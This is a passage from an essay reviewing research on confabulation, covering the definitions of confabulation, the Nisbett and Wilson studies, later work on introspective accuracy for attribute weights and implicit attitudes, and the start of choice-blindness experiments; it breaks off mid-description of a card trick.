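# Confabulation in human self-explanation: how it works, whether it is useful, and what it implies for AI self-reports

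## What confabulation is and what it would mean for it to be functional

To confabulate is to sincerely make a claim that one's evidence does not support. Neurologists introduced the term for patients with damaged memories who described things that had never happened to them. Psychologists and philosophers now also apply it to healthy people, mostly to the reasons they give for their own choices. People often explain a choice by something that played no part in it, and they believe the explanation. Some researchers consider this a defect, while others consider it a habit that does people good. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "confabulation" and "good".

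Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes a company director who has just hired Tim rather than Arya. Asked why, the director says that Tim presented more confidently and had more relevant work experience. In fact, Arya performed just as well and her CV showed just as much experience. The director chose Tim because of an implicit bias, an association that affects judgement without the person noticing it. Because the case is invented, Bortolotti can stipulate the true cause, which nobody can look up in real life. But the case is not evidence of how often hiring goes this way, and Murray and Finocchiaro, in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, point to meta-analyses that found only small or domain-specific effects of unconscious influences on behaviour.

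The director believes her answer, so she is not lying. But in Bortolotti's version she is wrong both about Tim's experience and about why she hired him, which makes her mistake different from an ordinary honest error. If she had misread a date on Tim's CV, credited him with five extra years and hired him for that, she would be wrong about his experience but right about why she hired him.

Self-deception is harder to distinguish from confabulation. A self-deceived person believes something despite having good evidence that it is false. Hirstein (2009), in *Introduction*, gives the example of a doctor who thinks he is fine despite having symptoms he would recognize as signs of serious cancer in anyone else. The director has no inkling of her bias, so she is not deceiving herself about it. She would be if she learned about implicit bias at a workshop and refused to apply the lesson to herself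 because she thinks of herself as an egalitarian. Bortolotti still counts this as confabulation, so the two categories overlap.

To rationalise is to construct, after acting, beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. People often go on to adopt them. Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, distinguishes rationalisation from confabulation by the speaker's aim. Confabulation fills a gap in what people know about themselves, while rationalisation protects their view of themselves as decent or sensible. In her example, someone walks past a beggar in icy rain without giving anything, then sees a friend stop and give. She tells herself that the beggar would only have spent the money on drugs. If she claims this was her reason at the time, she is both rationalising and confabulating. But she could also say that she gave nothing because she was cold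 and her wallet was hard to reach, and that refusing happened to be right anyway because the beggar would have bought drugs. That is rationalisation without confabulation, because she has reported the cause correctly. Jefferson thinks that few people can be this detached, since it means accepting that they did the right thing by accident. The two usually occur together, as in the director's answer, which fills a gap and also happens to be presentable.

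### From false memories to invented reasons

In the late nineteenth century, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients with what he called illusions of memory. Murray and Finocchiaro report that one of them said she had been out for a walk, although she plainly could not move about. Hirstein traces the technical term "Konfabulationen" to the neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke, who applied it in the early 1900s to the false memory reports of such patients. The Latin root means only "to talk with someone", but Hirstein supposes the neurologists had fables in mind.

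"Confabulation" originally meant a false report about a memory. Researchers later applied the word to patients who pointed to the wrong sample of fabric or added features to a drawing they were reproducing, though neither is a report in the ordinary sense. Clinicians also used it for people with no obvious memory disorder, such as paralysed patients who attributed their stillness to arthritis. The term then spread to healthy people, especially through Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which participants praised the quality of one pair of stockings among several identical pairs.

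Some writers resist extending the term "confabulation" to healthy people. The philosopher John Doris, for one, reserves it for clinical cases and calls the healthy ones rationalisations. Coltheart (2017), in *Confabulation and conversation*, argues for a wider use that covers amnesia, delusion and everyday life. The case for the wider use is that in each instance the person lacks the information needed to answer the question, fills the gap with something plausible, and means what she says. But an amnesic patient has lost the information through injury, whereas the director never had it. Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, note that the impairments behind confabulation probably have different neural bases and that no single theory explains how all cases arise. They therefore favour defining confabulation by its epistemic features, meaning how the claim relates to the evidence.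 Under such a definition, cases that share the name may not share a mechanism, so a finding about patients need not apply to shoppers or employers.

### Hirstein's six conditions

The best-known epistemic definition is Hirstein's. A person confabulates when she meets all six of these conditions:

1. She makes a claim (pointing or drawing will do as well as speech).
2. She believes it.
3. The thought behind it is ill-grounded, which is to say that it does not rest on evidence that would support it.
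4. She does not know that it is ill-grounded.
5. She should know this.
6. She is confident of the claim.

The director claims that she chose Tim for his experience, and she believes it. Her claim is ill-grounded because she has only a general idea of what makes a good hire to go on, but she does not know that it is ill-grounded. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, finds this fourth condition, not knowing that the claim is ill-grounded, too weak. Someone who believed that her claim was ill-grounded, but lacked sufficient reason for thinking so, would not "know" it and so would still meet the condition. His proposed fix is simple, and excludes people who justifiably believe that their claim is ill-grounded.

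The fifth condition causes trouble. Hirstein means "should" in roughly the sense in which a car in good order should move down the road. If the speaker's checking processes were working, they would have stopped the claim. That fits a patient with frontal damage, but it fits the director badly, since nothing in her brain has broken. Bernecker supports this objection with the principle that "ought" implies "can". The participants in the stocking study had no introspective access to the causes of their choice, so on his view they had no obligation to know that their explanations were ill-grounded, yet they are standard examples of confabulation. He argues that adding "under normal conditions" does not help, because biases and stereotypes are hidden from people even under normal conditions.

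Bortolotti's blog post *Confabulatory explanations* draws a distinction that eases this problem somewhat. People who praise one of several identical items can notice that the items are identical, but they can't be blamed for missing the true cause of their choice. Likewise, the director had both CVs in front of her, so she should have known that Tim did not have more experience. Whether she should have known that experience was not what moved her is a separate question, and she could not have found that out by introspection. Bernecker perhaps overlooks a middle position. A person can learn that explanations like the director's are generally unreliable without finding the cause of a particular choice, and a director who had learned this could at least have doubted her answer.

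Murray and Finocchiaro point out a further problem with the fifth condition. If confabulating means failing to do what a properly working mind would do, then confabulation is dysfunctional by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. An inquiry into whether it is functional therefore has to leave that condition out. The sixth condition, confidence, can be treated as a matter of degree, since a director who says "I suppose it was his experience" is doing much the same thing as one who says it firmly. This leaves a definition of confabulation as making a sincere but ill-grounded claim.

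### Ill-grounded rather than false

Many definitions in the clinical literature require confabulations to be false. Bernecker collects several, which refer to false memories, false narratives or manifestly incorrect beliefs. The objection is that a confabulator can be right by luck. Hirstein imagines a Korsakoff's patient who is asked what day it is and correctly says Tuesday. The patient has answered the same question wrongly four times before, and he knows no more about the calendar now than he did then. A definition that requires falsehood would count his earlier answers as confabulations but exclude this one, only because the day happened to be Tuesday.

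The same can happen with reasons. Suppose that Tim did have more experience, that this tipped the director's choice, and that she would have cited experience whatever had tipped it. Her explanation is true, but it is still a confabulation, because she drew it from her idea of a good hire and not from anything to do with this decision. Although Bortolotti accepts that most confabulations are false, the distinction between confabulated and false explanations matters for measurement. Someone who counts only wrong explanations will miss confabulations that happen to be true, and a high rate of correct explanations does not show that people have special access to their own minds.

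Bernecker thinks that "ill-grounded" fails too, at least for memory. On some theories, a belief is justified if it fits well with the person's other beliefs, and a confabulated story may fit very well. He proposes looking at causal history instead. A genuine memory depends on the earlier experience, so the person would not seem to remember it if it had not happened, whereas a confabulation lacks this dependence. His theory covers only memory, but it is useful to ask a similar question about reasons, namely whether the person would have given a different explanation if something else had caused the choice. If the director would have cited experience in any case, her answer carries no information about what caused her choice.

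### What a self-explanation can get wrong

A person who explains a choice can be wrong about what she prefers, why she prefers it, or whether the reason she gives would justify the preference. She can be wrong about one of these and right about the others. Bortolotti insists that when people confabulate about their reasons, this does not affect their knowledge of what they prefer. The director knows that she chose Tim, and she stands by the choice. Bortolotti sets aside experiments in which people defend choices they never made. She argues that requiring people to know what caused an attitude before they can claim to know that they have it would ask too much of anyone.

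The third can be sound even when the second is not. Bortolotti's invented shopper Freya chooses a nightgown because it hangs on the right, but says she chose it because it is softer. Her explanation is wrong, but the nightgown is softer, which is a decent reason to buy it, and she has acquired no false belief about the goods. The director has done worse, because to maintain her explanation she must also believe that Arya was less confident and less experienced.

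Most of the argument is over the second, and Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, disputes that people get it wrong nearly as often as psychologists suppose. In his example, Frank hires Arno rather than Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. Maureen is at least as fast, and a gender bias produced Frank's false belief. According to Sandis, Frank acted on Arno's supposed speed and reports that reason correctly. The bias explains why he saw the candidates as he did, so it is a cause of his having that reason rather than a competing reason. Sandis treats the stocking study the same way, arguing that the participants reported their reasons correctly even though they were wrong about the stockings.

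Frank and the director look identical from the outside, but they differ in the order of events. Either the bias first made one candidate look better and that led to the choice, or the bias settled the choice and the person thought of the candidate's merits only when asked. Sandis accepts a counterfactual test, on which a stated reason made no difference if the hidden cause would have produced the same action whatever the person took her reason to be. To apply it, one could show Frank the typing scores before he decides. If he no longer prefers Arno, speed was his reason. If he still prefers Arno but now cites his telephone manner, speed probably was not his reason. Sandis is right that finding a hidden cause does not by itself refute the stated reason. His further claim, that no evidence shows people to be systematically deceived about their reasons, depends on the results of experiments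 that can distinguish the two orders.

### Four meanings of "functional"

Someone who calls confabulation functional may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one of them often does duty for another.

The most ambitious claim is that confabulation has a purpose, meaning that evolution, or some other process of selection or design, kept the tendency because of something it does. A present benefit does not establish this. Bortolotti, following McKay and Dennett, separates biological adaptiveness, which concerns survival and reproduction, from psychological adaptiveness, which concerns wellbeing and good functioning. She notes that either can occur without the other. Direct evidence would have to show that people who differed in the tendency left different numbers of descendants because of it, and such evidence is hard to get for any mental trait. The next best evidence is a close fit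 between the behaviour and its supposed function. For example, if people invent reasons in order to look predictable to others, they should invent fewer when nobody will hear the answer.

A second claim is that confabulation benefits people on average, whatever its history. Testing this means comparing what later happens to people who do and do not confabulate, preferably assigned at random, and counting harms as well as benefits. Jefferson's cases show why single examples are weak evidence. A man who gives to a beggar out of fear, but tells himself he did it because one should help those in need, may feel bound to help the next one, while the woman who told herself that beggars buy drugs may feel free to walk past them for years. It also matters whose benefits are counted, since the director's answer may help her confidence while Arya is still out of a job.

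The by-product claim is more modest. Coltheart holds that people have a general drive for causal understanding, which is useful, and that this drive produces confabulation when they lack information. Murray and Finocchiaro describe a conflict between two useful processes. A shopper choosing among identical boxes of pasta does well to take one more or less at random, but when someone asks why she took that one, she also has an interest in seeming predictable, so she invents a reason. They call their theory teleological (based on purpose), but this part of it supports the by-product claim at least as well. To show that confabulation is a by-product, researchers would have to find the same process operating without producing confabulation, and show that it explains everything about confabulation. There are also alternatives to a general drive. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations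 for self-knowledge*, traces confabulation to people's desire to have met an obligation to explain their attitudes by reasons. Stammers (2018), in *Confabulation, Explanation, and the Pursuit of Resonant Meaning*, contrasts Coltheart's view with one on which patients' confabulations are stories that create social meaning. A general drive, unlike a felt obligation to explain oneself, predicts that people will invent explanations for a neighbour's choices just as readily as for their own. A by-product can also be harmful, so the claim that confabulation is harmless needs separate evidence.

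Finally, confabulation may be better than the alternatives open to the person. Murray and Finocchiaro claim that confabulating can be expected to satisfy more of people's rational desires than not confabulating would. They argue that joint projects need predictable partners, which is true, but a shopper who honestly says "I just took the nearest box" hardly looks erratic. Bortolotti is more careful about what the alternatives are. Sometimes the true explanation is unavailable to the person, and sometimes the person has encountered it but resists it for their own comfort or dismisses it as too odd to be relevant. Only in the first case are they unable to give the accurate answer, and even then they could admit ignorance. The notion of epistemic innocence includes this comparison with alternatives, since it applies to ill-grounded beliefs that bring a significant epistemic benefit the person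 could not otherwise get. A proper test would randomly assign people to explain a choice freely, say that they do not know, hear the best available account of what influenced them, or offer a guess and label it as one, and would then follow what they believe and do. The comparison needs the labelled guess because it may bring most of the benefits of answering while producing far fewer false beliefs.

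## How accurately people report the causes of their choices

Replacing confident explanations with labelled guesses makes sense only if the confident explanations are often wrong. Many psychologists have believed since the late 1970s that such explanations are often wrong, largely because of the review and experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977. More recently, researchers have found that people can describe some features of their choices very accurately. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the older experiments mostly asked about influences that were hard to spot, while the newer ones asked about features that participants had in front of them.

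### Causal theories in place of introspection

A person who is asked for her mother's maiden name can usually give it at once, but if asked how she retrieved it, she can only say that it came to her. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that judgement, choice and problem solving work in much the same way. They argued that people know a great deal about the products of their thinking, including what they feel, prefer and intend, but have little or no direct access to the process that led from a stimulus to a response.

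People who can't explain how they retrieved a memory can still fluently answer "Why do you like him?" Nisbett and Wilson suggest that such answers come from causal theories, which are general beliefs about what usually causes a kind of behaviour, rather than from introspection. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have no memory of how his enjoyment arose. He may instead have asked himself why people enjoy parties, thought of liking the guests, and quickly checked that his worst enemies had not been there, which is the only step that required private information.

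Some causal theories are explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. Others are cultural assumptions, such as the belief that a gift of flowers pleases the recipient. Others come from observation, as when a golfer notices that he is always grouchy after a bad round. When people have no ready theory, they can look for a resemblance in meaning between the supposed cause and the effect. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that observation contributes less than it seems to. They cite experiments by Chapman and Chapman in which people overlooked strong correlations they had no reason to expect and saw correlations they expected where none existed.

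Causal theories can be true. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and leaves, the man will say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and he will be right. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right whenever the real cause comes easily to mind, seems likely to produce the effect, and has few plausible rivals. But they don't think the man found the answer by introspection, since anyone who knew about the blow would have given the same one. Their thesis therefore predicts that researchers should be able to tell in advance which reports will be accurate, and that people should in general explain their own responses no better than observers do.

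### Stockings, detergents and a drowned child

Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study began as a failed experiment on smell, in which people responded to the position of the garments instead. Posing as consumer researchers in stores, the experimenters asked passersby which of four garments was the best quality. One group of 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and another group of 52 judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Both groups favoured garments on the right, and people chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

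In Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The list included eight hidden cues for particular answers. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide". On average, the cues doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as a reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

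About a third of the students agreed, when asked directly, that the word pairs had probably affected them. To check whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson estimated how many students each word pair had influenced by subtracting the number of target answers expected without it from the number given with it. They divided the number of students who reported an influence by this estimate. If exactly the influenced students had reported it, the result would have been 100% for every word pair. The results ranged from 0 to 244%, so some word pairs had an effect that no student reported, and others were reported as an influence by far more students than they had affected.

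People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moved the students said they were, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. In another study, the experimenters ran a power saw in the corridor while students watched a documentary. The noise did not lower the students' ratings of the film, but 55% believed it had lowered at least one of theirs. A badly focused projector also had no effect on the ratings, but in that case most students correctly said so.

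Wilson and Nisbett published four experiments of this design in 1978 and found the same pattern of errors in both directions. These results do not give a general rate of error, because Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected participants to be wrong. They add that they chose badly, since most of the stimuli they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did matter. This makes the sample less biased than they had intended, but it also shows that the participants' task was hard, because even the two psychologists who designed the materials could not tell which parts would have an effect.

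### The observer comparison

To investigate where people's explanations come from, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows used an observer comparison, which tests whether people report the causes of their behaviour better than outsiders do. An error rate alone, whether high or low, would not show the source of the explanations. As Nisbett and Wilson describe the study, women read a long application portfolio from a woman who wanted to work as a crisis-centre counsellor. The experimenters varied five things: whether she was described as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

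The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible they thought she was. They then said how each factor had influenced each rating. The observers saw no portfolio and answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was physically attractive would influence them. Nisbett and Bellows measured the average true effect of each factor by comparing readers who had that piece of information with readers who did not. For each rating, they then correlated these effects with the average reported influence of the factors.

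| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

As Nisbett and Bellows had predicted, readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, because the culture has clear rules about what counts as a sign of intelligence. But observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, readers did no better than chance, and observers did about as badly.

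Agreement between readers and observers is stronger evidence where both groups were wrong. When both were right, the readers may have known the answer while the observers worked it out. It is much harder to explain why readers with access to their own thinking would make the same mistakes as people who had never seen the portfolio. The results for liking, sympathy and flexibility, where both groups were wrong, therefore support shared causal theories, while the result for intelligence, where both were right, leaves open how the readers reached their answers. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that the test is confounded because it treats the similarity of the two groups as evidence of no access. This objection is strongest against the intelligence ratings. They also argue that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up under an analysis of demand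 characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter hopes to hear.

The correlations are also imprecise, because each rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. Averaging can also hide self-knowledge. If all the readers underestimated the effect of the spilled coffee, but those it put off most also reported the largest effect, they would know something about their own reactions that the averages didn't show. In a 1978 reply to Nisbett and Wilson, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that several of these studies used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data and found what they considered clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. They recommended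 that researchers study when people have this access rather than whether they have it.

Nisbett and Wilson still used the experiment to propose a stricter test of awareness. Psychologists had accepted a correct report as proof, but Nisbett and Wilson would count a report only if it was more accurate than that of an observer who knew the stimulus and the response in general terms. Even a report that passes this test doesn't quite prove introspection. Nisbett and Wilson point out that a person may know that she has always loathed being slapped on the back, or that she was not listening when someone spoke. Such knowledge can make her explanations more accurate than an observer's even if she cannot observe the process itself.

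### What a single participant could have known

The position effect in the stocking study appears only when someone compares many people's choices. Each shopper looked at four pairs once and picked one, so she never found out what she would have picked if the interviewer had rearranged the table. By introspecting, a person might learn what she noticed and compared, but she could hardly learn how she would have behaved in a situation she was never in.

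The word-pair study has the same problem. About 10% of students gave the target answer without the cue, and about 20% with it. If the cues didn't stop anyone from giving the target answer, roughly half of the cued students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. One who explained that his mother used Tide may have been right, but he couldn't have known whether he would have said it without the cue. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the stimuli may often have been necessary but not sufficient, so participants could have been correct in calling something else more important.

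The shoppers who denied that position had influenced them may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have carried over a shopping habit of holding off on the first garments in favour of later ones. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches to each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the last. She will end up with the right-most pair even though position itself did not influence her choice. If she had started from the right, she would have ended up with the left-most pair. Ben Newell and David Shanks raised this kind of objection in their critical review *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), arguing that a test of awareness must cover the information that actually drove the decision. Researchers could settle the matter by having some shoppers start from the right and asking everyone about order as well as position.

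*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. On this view, the shopper could introspect on her comparing and settling, but the experimenters were asking about the causes of that process. The article also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and retrospection for introspection, and so unfairly blame introspection for errors people make in working out or remembering why they chose.

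This defence seems right about introspection, but it gives little reason to trust people's explanations of their choices. Someone who asks a shopper why she chose a pair usually wants to know what caused the choice, and the shopper answers as though she knew. If she can observe herself deciding but not the causes of her decision, she has weaker grounds for her answer than she supposes. The subtitle of Peter White's 1988 review of the debate, *Knowing More About What We Can Tell*, mentions both "introspective access and causal report accuracy". It helps to distinguish the two, because a person may have access to some of her thinking and still misreport the cause of her choice, or report the cause correctly without any access.

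The stocking study is good evidence of confabulation, although it does not show that shoppers lack access to their decisions. Even if Sandis is right that the shoppers reported their reasons correctly, they had no good evidence that one of several identical pairs was better. They also had no good grounds for denying that position affected their choice, even if the denial happened to be true, because nobody had seen what a different arrangement would do.

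When Nisbett and Wilson described the word-pair study to observers, the observers' guesses about which cues would work correlated with the students' reports about which cues had worked. Both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the cues' real effects. The students could not see the group averages, but if they had been even dimly aware of the cues' influence, they should have reported the stronger cues more often than the weaker ones, and they did not.

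### A hundred choices between homes

Many decisions don't involve a hidden prompt. A person choosing a home compares sizes, kitchens and locations, but she may not know how much each factor influences her choice. In studies that Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how heavily they relied on various indicators, and researchers estimated their actual reliance from their judgements. The stated and estimated weights differed considerably, but almost every study found some correspondence between them. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson attributed this correspondence to training, since a clinician can recite the rules of diagnosis without observing himself apply them. They wanted researchers to check whether a stockbroker's account of his own weights predicts his judgements any better than his account of his neighbour's.

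*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports a modern version that includes the observer comparison. The researchers recruited 300 Americans online for each of three studies, matched to the national population by age, race and gender. Two studies used hypothetical homes to rent and the third used real films. Each participant made 100 choices between two options. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. To discourage careless clicking, the researchers made participants wait seven seconds before each choice. In the film study, participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, which gave them a reason to choose seriously.

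The researchers then worked out from the choices how each person had decided. Their basic model gives every attribute a weight, *w*, for how much the person cares about it, and gives every option a score, *x*, on each attribute. The value of an option is the weighted sum

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉,

and the person tends to choose the option with the higher value. Take someone who puts a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.415. Home B scores 0.3 and 0.9, so its value is 0.405, and she narrowly prefers A.

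People often simplify this calculation. They may choose on a single attribute, count all the attributes they care about equally, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Someone who counted size and kitchen equally would choose B, by 1.2 to 0.7. Because different weights and shortcuts lead to different choices, researchers can estimate from 100 choices which ones a person used. The shortcuts can be combined, and Morris and colleagues distinguished six methods, including the full weighted sum, which only 40% of participants used. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, which probably distorted their estimates of how much people know.

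After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read a description of each shortcut and said whether it matched what they had done. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine stated weights with the nine fitted weights.

| | Homes, same set of choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
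| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, counting only each person's three highest weights | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Participants reported their weights fairly accurately. On a scale from −1 to 1, stated and fitted weights differed on average by 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and by 0.21 for films. Participants were less accurate about their method. They were right two to three times as often as the one in six expected from guessing, but more than half got some part of their method wrong.

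Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists and others in the field to predict the results for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. The same experts predicted the share of correct method reports almost perfectly, at 36%. They seem to have underestimated people's specific ability to know how much they care about the things they are comparing.

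The researchers paired new participants, as observers, with people from one of the home studies and the film study. Each observer saw all of the other person's choices, estimated the weights and method that person had used, and earned more money for greater accuracy. This was a tougher test than Nisbett and Bellows's, whose observers had only a general description. The observers did fairly well, but their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the original participants'. The original participants were also somewhat better at reporting the method, although they had no money at stake.

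This goes against Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that people explain themselves no better than observers do. But the advantage may not come from introspection. A participant may remember how she chose between real flats, or know that she is the sort of person who hates a small home. Morris and colleagues doubt that such knowledge explains the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their weights, and observers who resembled their partners demographically did no better than other observers. However, similarity of age or race is a poor measure of whether an observer shares someone's view of herself, so the second result is weak evidence against this explanation.

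People also have a kind of private knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson expressly allowed for, which is knowledge of their own intentions. Early in the task, a participant might decide to choose mainly by size. She would know this rule because she had adopted it, so she would be right about what drove her choices, and more accurate than an observer who had to infer the rule from them. This self-knowledge is real and would help someone asking why she chose a home, but it gives no reason to think that she would also notice influences outside her plan.

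### Limits of the weight-report method

The design favoured participants who could put their method into words. About half of the people in the home studies chose on a single attribute, so they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly, so they do not explain the result. But showing people nine labelled attributes in a table and asking them to make 100 similar choices probably encourages them to find a rule and stick to it. Few people choose a home this way, and even fewer choose a friend or an employee this way.

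Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. The instruction may have helped people observe a process they would have used anyway, or it may have changed the process and made it easier to describe. Every group received the instruction, so the results cannot separate these possibilities or show how well people explain their choices when asked unexpectedly.

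The fitted weights are a proxy for how participants actually made their choices. The model assumes that each person kept the same weights throughout and that attributes did not interact, so it would miss someone who cared about the kitchen only in large homes. Morris and colleagues argue that such errors add noise, and that true accuracy is therefore higher than their figures. That follows if the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in people's reports. But a person who thinks her choices were simpler than they were may describe them in the same terms as a simple model, and her report and the model would then agree with each other more closely than either agrees with the truth.

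The task also wasn't designed to detect outside influences. Participants reported on nine attributes that they had read roughly 100 times, all of them sensible reasons for preferring a home or a film. Someone could report her weights perfectly and still slightly favor whichever option appeared on the right. Subtle visual cues are known to alter how people make such choices, so Morris and colleagues suggest introducing a cue whose effect is hard to predict and testing whether participants can say how their method changed. Accurate answers would be hard to explain by common theories about what causes choices or by participants' knowledge of their own habits. Researchers have since applied the weight-report design to language models, whose actual attribute weights they can set in advance by training.

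### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

The director who hired Tim because of an implicit bias was unaware of it, but in 2014 Hahn and colleagues found that people could predict their results on tests of implicit bias fairly accurately. The study used the Implicit Association Test (IAT), the usual measure, in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Someone who is quicker when one social group shares a key with pleasant words than when another group does scores as favouring the first group. Participants predicted their results on five such tests, each comparing a different pair of groups, before taking them. Psychologists had long assumed that people were typically unaware of their implicit biases, and some had built unawareness into the definition of an implicit attitude.

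Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, meta-analysed 17 exact replications. In all 17, participants could predict on which pairs of groups they would show more bias and on which less. The average within-person correlation between predictions and results, after a statistical correction, was 0.56. It was higher in laboratory studies (0.61) than online (0.37), and higher among students (0.60) than among the general public (0.36). Goedderz and colleagues report that predictions reflected more than knowledge of which biases are common, so participants were apparently not just describing the average person. A later article, *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025), reports accurate predictions for other implicit measures and prediction tasks.

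The 17 studies were not independent of the original research, since its author ran or closely supervised them. Morris and Kurdi, in *Awareness of implicit attitudes*, used a very similar procedure online with a fairly diverse sample of adults and found a considerably smaller effect than the original studies. This fits the difference between laboratory and online studies in the meta-analysis. People can predict their scores to some degree, but the figure for students in a laboratory is a poor estimate of how well other people can.

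It is also unclear how participants predict their scores. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris point out in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* that these tests used familiar targets such as racial groups. Participants could infer their scores from what they know about these groups and about their own upbringing and opinions, without sensing the attitude directly. To remove this advantage, experimenters need to use targets that participants have never encountered and create attitudes toward them during the experiment.

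Even if the director correctly predicted that she would favour men over women on an IAT, she might still not know whether this attitude affected her choice of Tim. Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people can know their own mental states, including their attitudes. But whether an attitude changed a particular decision is a causal question, and to answer it she would need to know how she would have judged the same CV under another name. Still, a person who can foresee her biases has less excuse for being sure that they didn't affect her decision.

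### When people's reports are accurate

People report a cause most accurately when it was in front of them and is the kind of thing people regard as a reason. Both were true in the home and film studies, and for the readers who rated the counsellor's intelligence. Training helps too, especially with regular feedback. Nisbett and Wilson expect university admissions officers to know roughly how they weigh grades, and car mechanics to know what makes them suspect the ignition, because both have learned rules and are told when they break them.

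People are worst at reporting influences that nobody would offer as a reason, such as the order in which they saw the options, the contrast with whatever came just before, or an irrelevant number that served as a starting point for an estimate. They also tend to overlook things that did not happen, such as a friendly remark that an acquaintance failed to make. And they expect large effects to have large causes. Nisbett and Wilson mention insomniacs who blamed stress or chronic anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette before bed. Nisbett and Wilson also predict that explanations become less accurate and more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was present and fill in what is usually there. Their own experiments did not test this, since they questioned people within seconds or minutes.

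People may also report the causes of their choices more accurately when they pay attention to their thinking as they choose. Morris and colleagues found that individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and they suspect that some participants watched their own thinking more closely than others. They could test this by training some participants to watch their thinking, or by giving only half of the sample the instruction to pay attention to it.

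People's confidence in their explanations is probably a poor guide to whether those explanations are accurate. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people feel confident when they have a few salient and plausible causes to choose from, whether or not those causes affected the choice. Morris and colleagues found that participants' scores on questionnaires about how reflective and insightful they were did not predict how accurately they reported the causes of their choices. A director who compared a hundred pairs of CVs could probably say how much she valued experience. She would be much less likely to know if the name at the top of the CV had also swayed her, and she could give her answer about experience with the same confidence either way.

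## How people explain choices they did not make

Because Nisbett and Wilson relied mostly on group averages, they could not tell which participants had given a wrong reason. In 2005, researchers at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by letting people choose an option, secretly handing them one they had turned down, and asking why they had chosen it.

### One trial with two faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter holds up two photographs of women's faces, each with a copy of the other hidden behind it, and asks the participant which face she finds more attractive. After she points to one, he lays both photographs face down and slides her the card hidden behind her choice, while his sleeve covers the photograph she pointed to. She picks up the card and sees the face she rejected,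 and the experimenter asks why she chose it.

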